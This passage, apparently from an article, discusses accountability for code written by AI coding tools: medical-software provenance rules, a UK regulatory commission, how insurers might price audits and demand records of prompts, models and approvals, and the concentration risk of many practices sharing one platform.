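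Medical software engineers call code whose history they can't establish "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. IEC 62304, the main international standard for medical software, uses the term for ready-made components and for older code without adequate development records. A device maker can use SOUP, but has to specify what the component must do and check published lists of its known faults. Code from a chat that nobody saved fits the second description well, but it is harder to manage than a popular package because it has no other users to find its faults and nobody publishes a list of them.

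The UK has been considering how to change its own rules. *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published on 10 September by the MHRA, the country's medicines and devices regulator, gives one of its three chapters to "system-wide responsibility and safe management". The commission's chairs, a hospital doctor and a general practitioner, report that the public wants accountability to remain clear. But the commission covers AI used in healthcare, and rules for medical AI would not necessarily apply to the booking app, because it is ordinary software that was written by an AI system but contains no AI when it runs.

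### What an insurer would want to see

Insurance could ensure that patients are compensated even if the practice has only £20,000. It could also give practices less reason to be careful. If an insurer charges every practice £3,000 a year regardless of what checks it does, an owner who spends £800 on an audit saves nothing on the premium. If it charges £1,000 to practices with an audit and £3,000 to those without, the audit pays for itself within the year. So insurers need a way to tell the two kinds of practice apart.

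Charpentier thinks insurers should look at the records of how code was changed. In one example, a coding assistant changes a login check, the tests pass and somebody approves the change. Months later, a customer claims that the change let through an unauthorised transaction. The insurer needs to know who asked for the change, which model made it, what else it altered, which tests ran and who approved it. If nobody kept this information, the insurer may not be able to work out what caused the loss or defend the claim.

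Charpentier therefore wants insurers to ask how a company uses AI, not just whether it does. They should ask whether it keeps records of its prompts, model versions and approvals, whether agents can run commands or contact outside services, and whether someone other than the person who prompted the tool reviews the riskiest code. A low-risk internal prototype would need fewer records than code that handles logins or payments. The article offers no data on losses. Charpentier accepts that studies haven't shown AI-written code to be less secure overall than human-written code, but argues that a loss is harder to investigate when nobody can reconstruct how the code was produced.

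Insurers also worry about many customers having the same fault. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 practices, each with a 3% yearly chance of a leak. If the leaks are independent, the insurer can expect close to 300 claims in most years and set its prices accordingly. If all 10,000 practices built their apps on one platform, a single fault could produce 10,000 claims in the same week. That could bankrupt the insurer even if claims still averaged 300 a year over a century.

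Charpentier's title refers to "silent" cyber risk, the insurance term for losses that a policy neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes. The physiotherapist's professional insurance may well leave it unclear whether software built by an AI system for the policyholder is covered, so it would be sensible to ask the insurer for a written answer. The practice could also, at almost no cost, save the chat history, a dated copy of each version of the app, the results of its test bookings and the engineer's report, preferably somewhere other than the platform that hosts the app.
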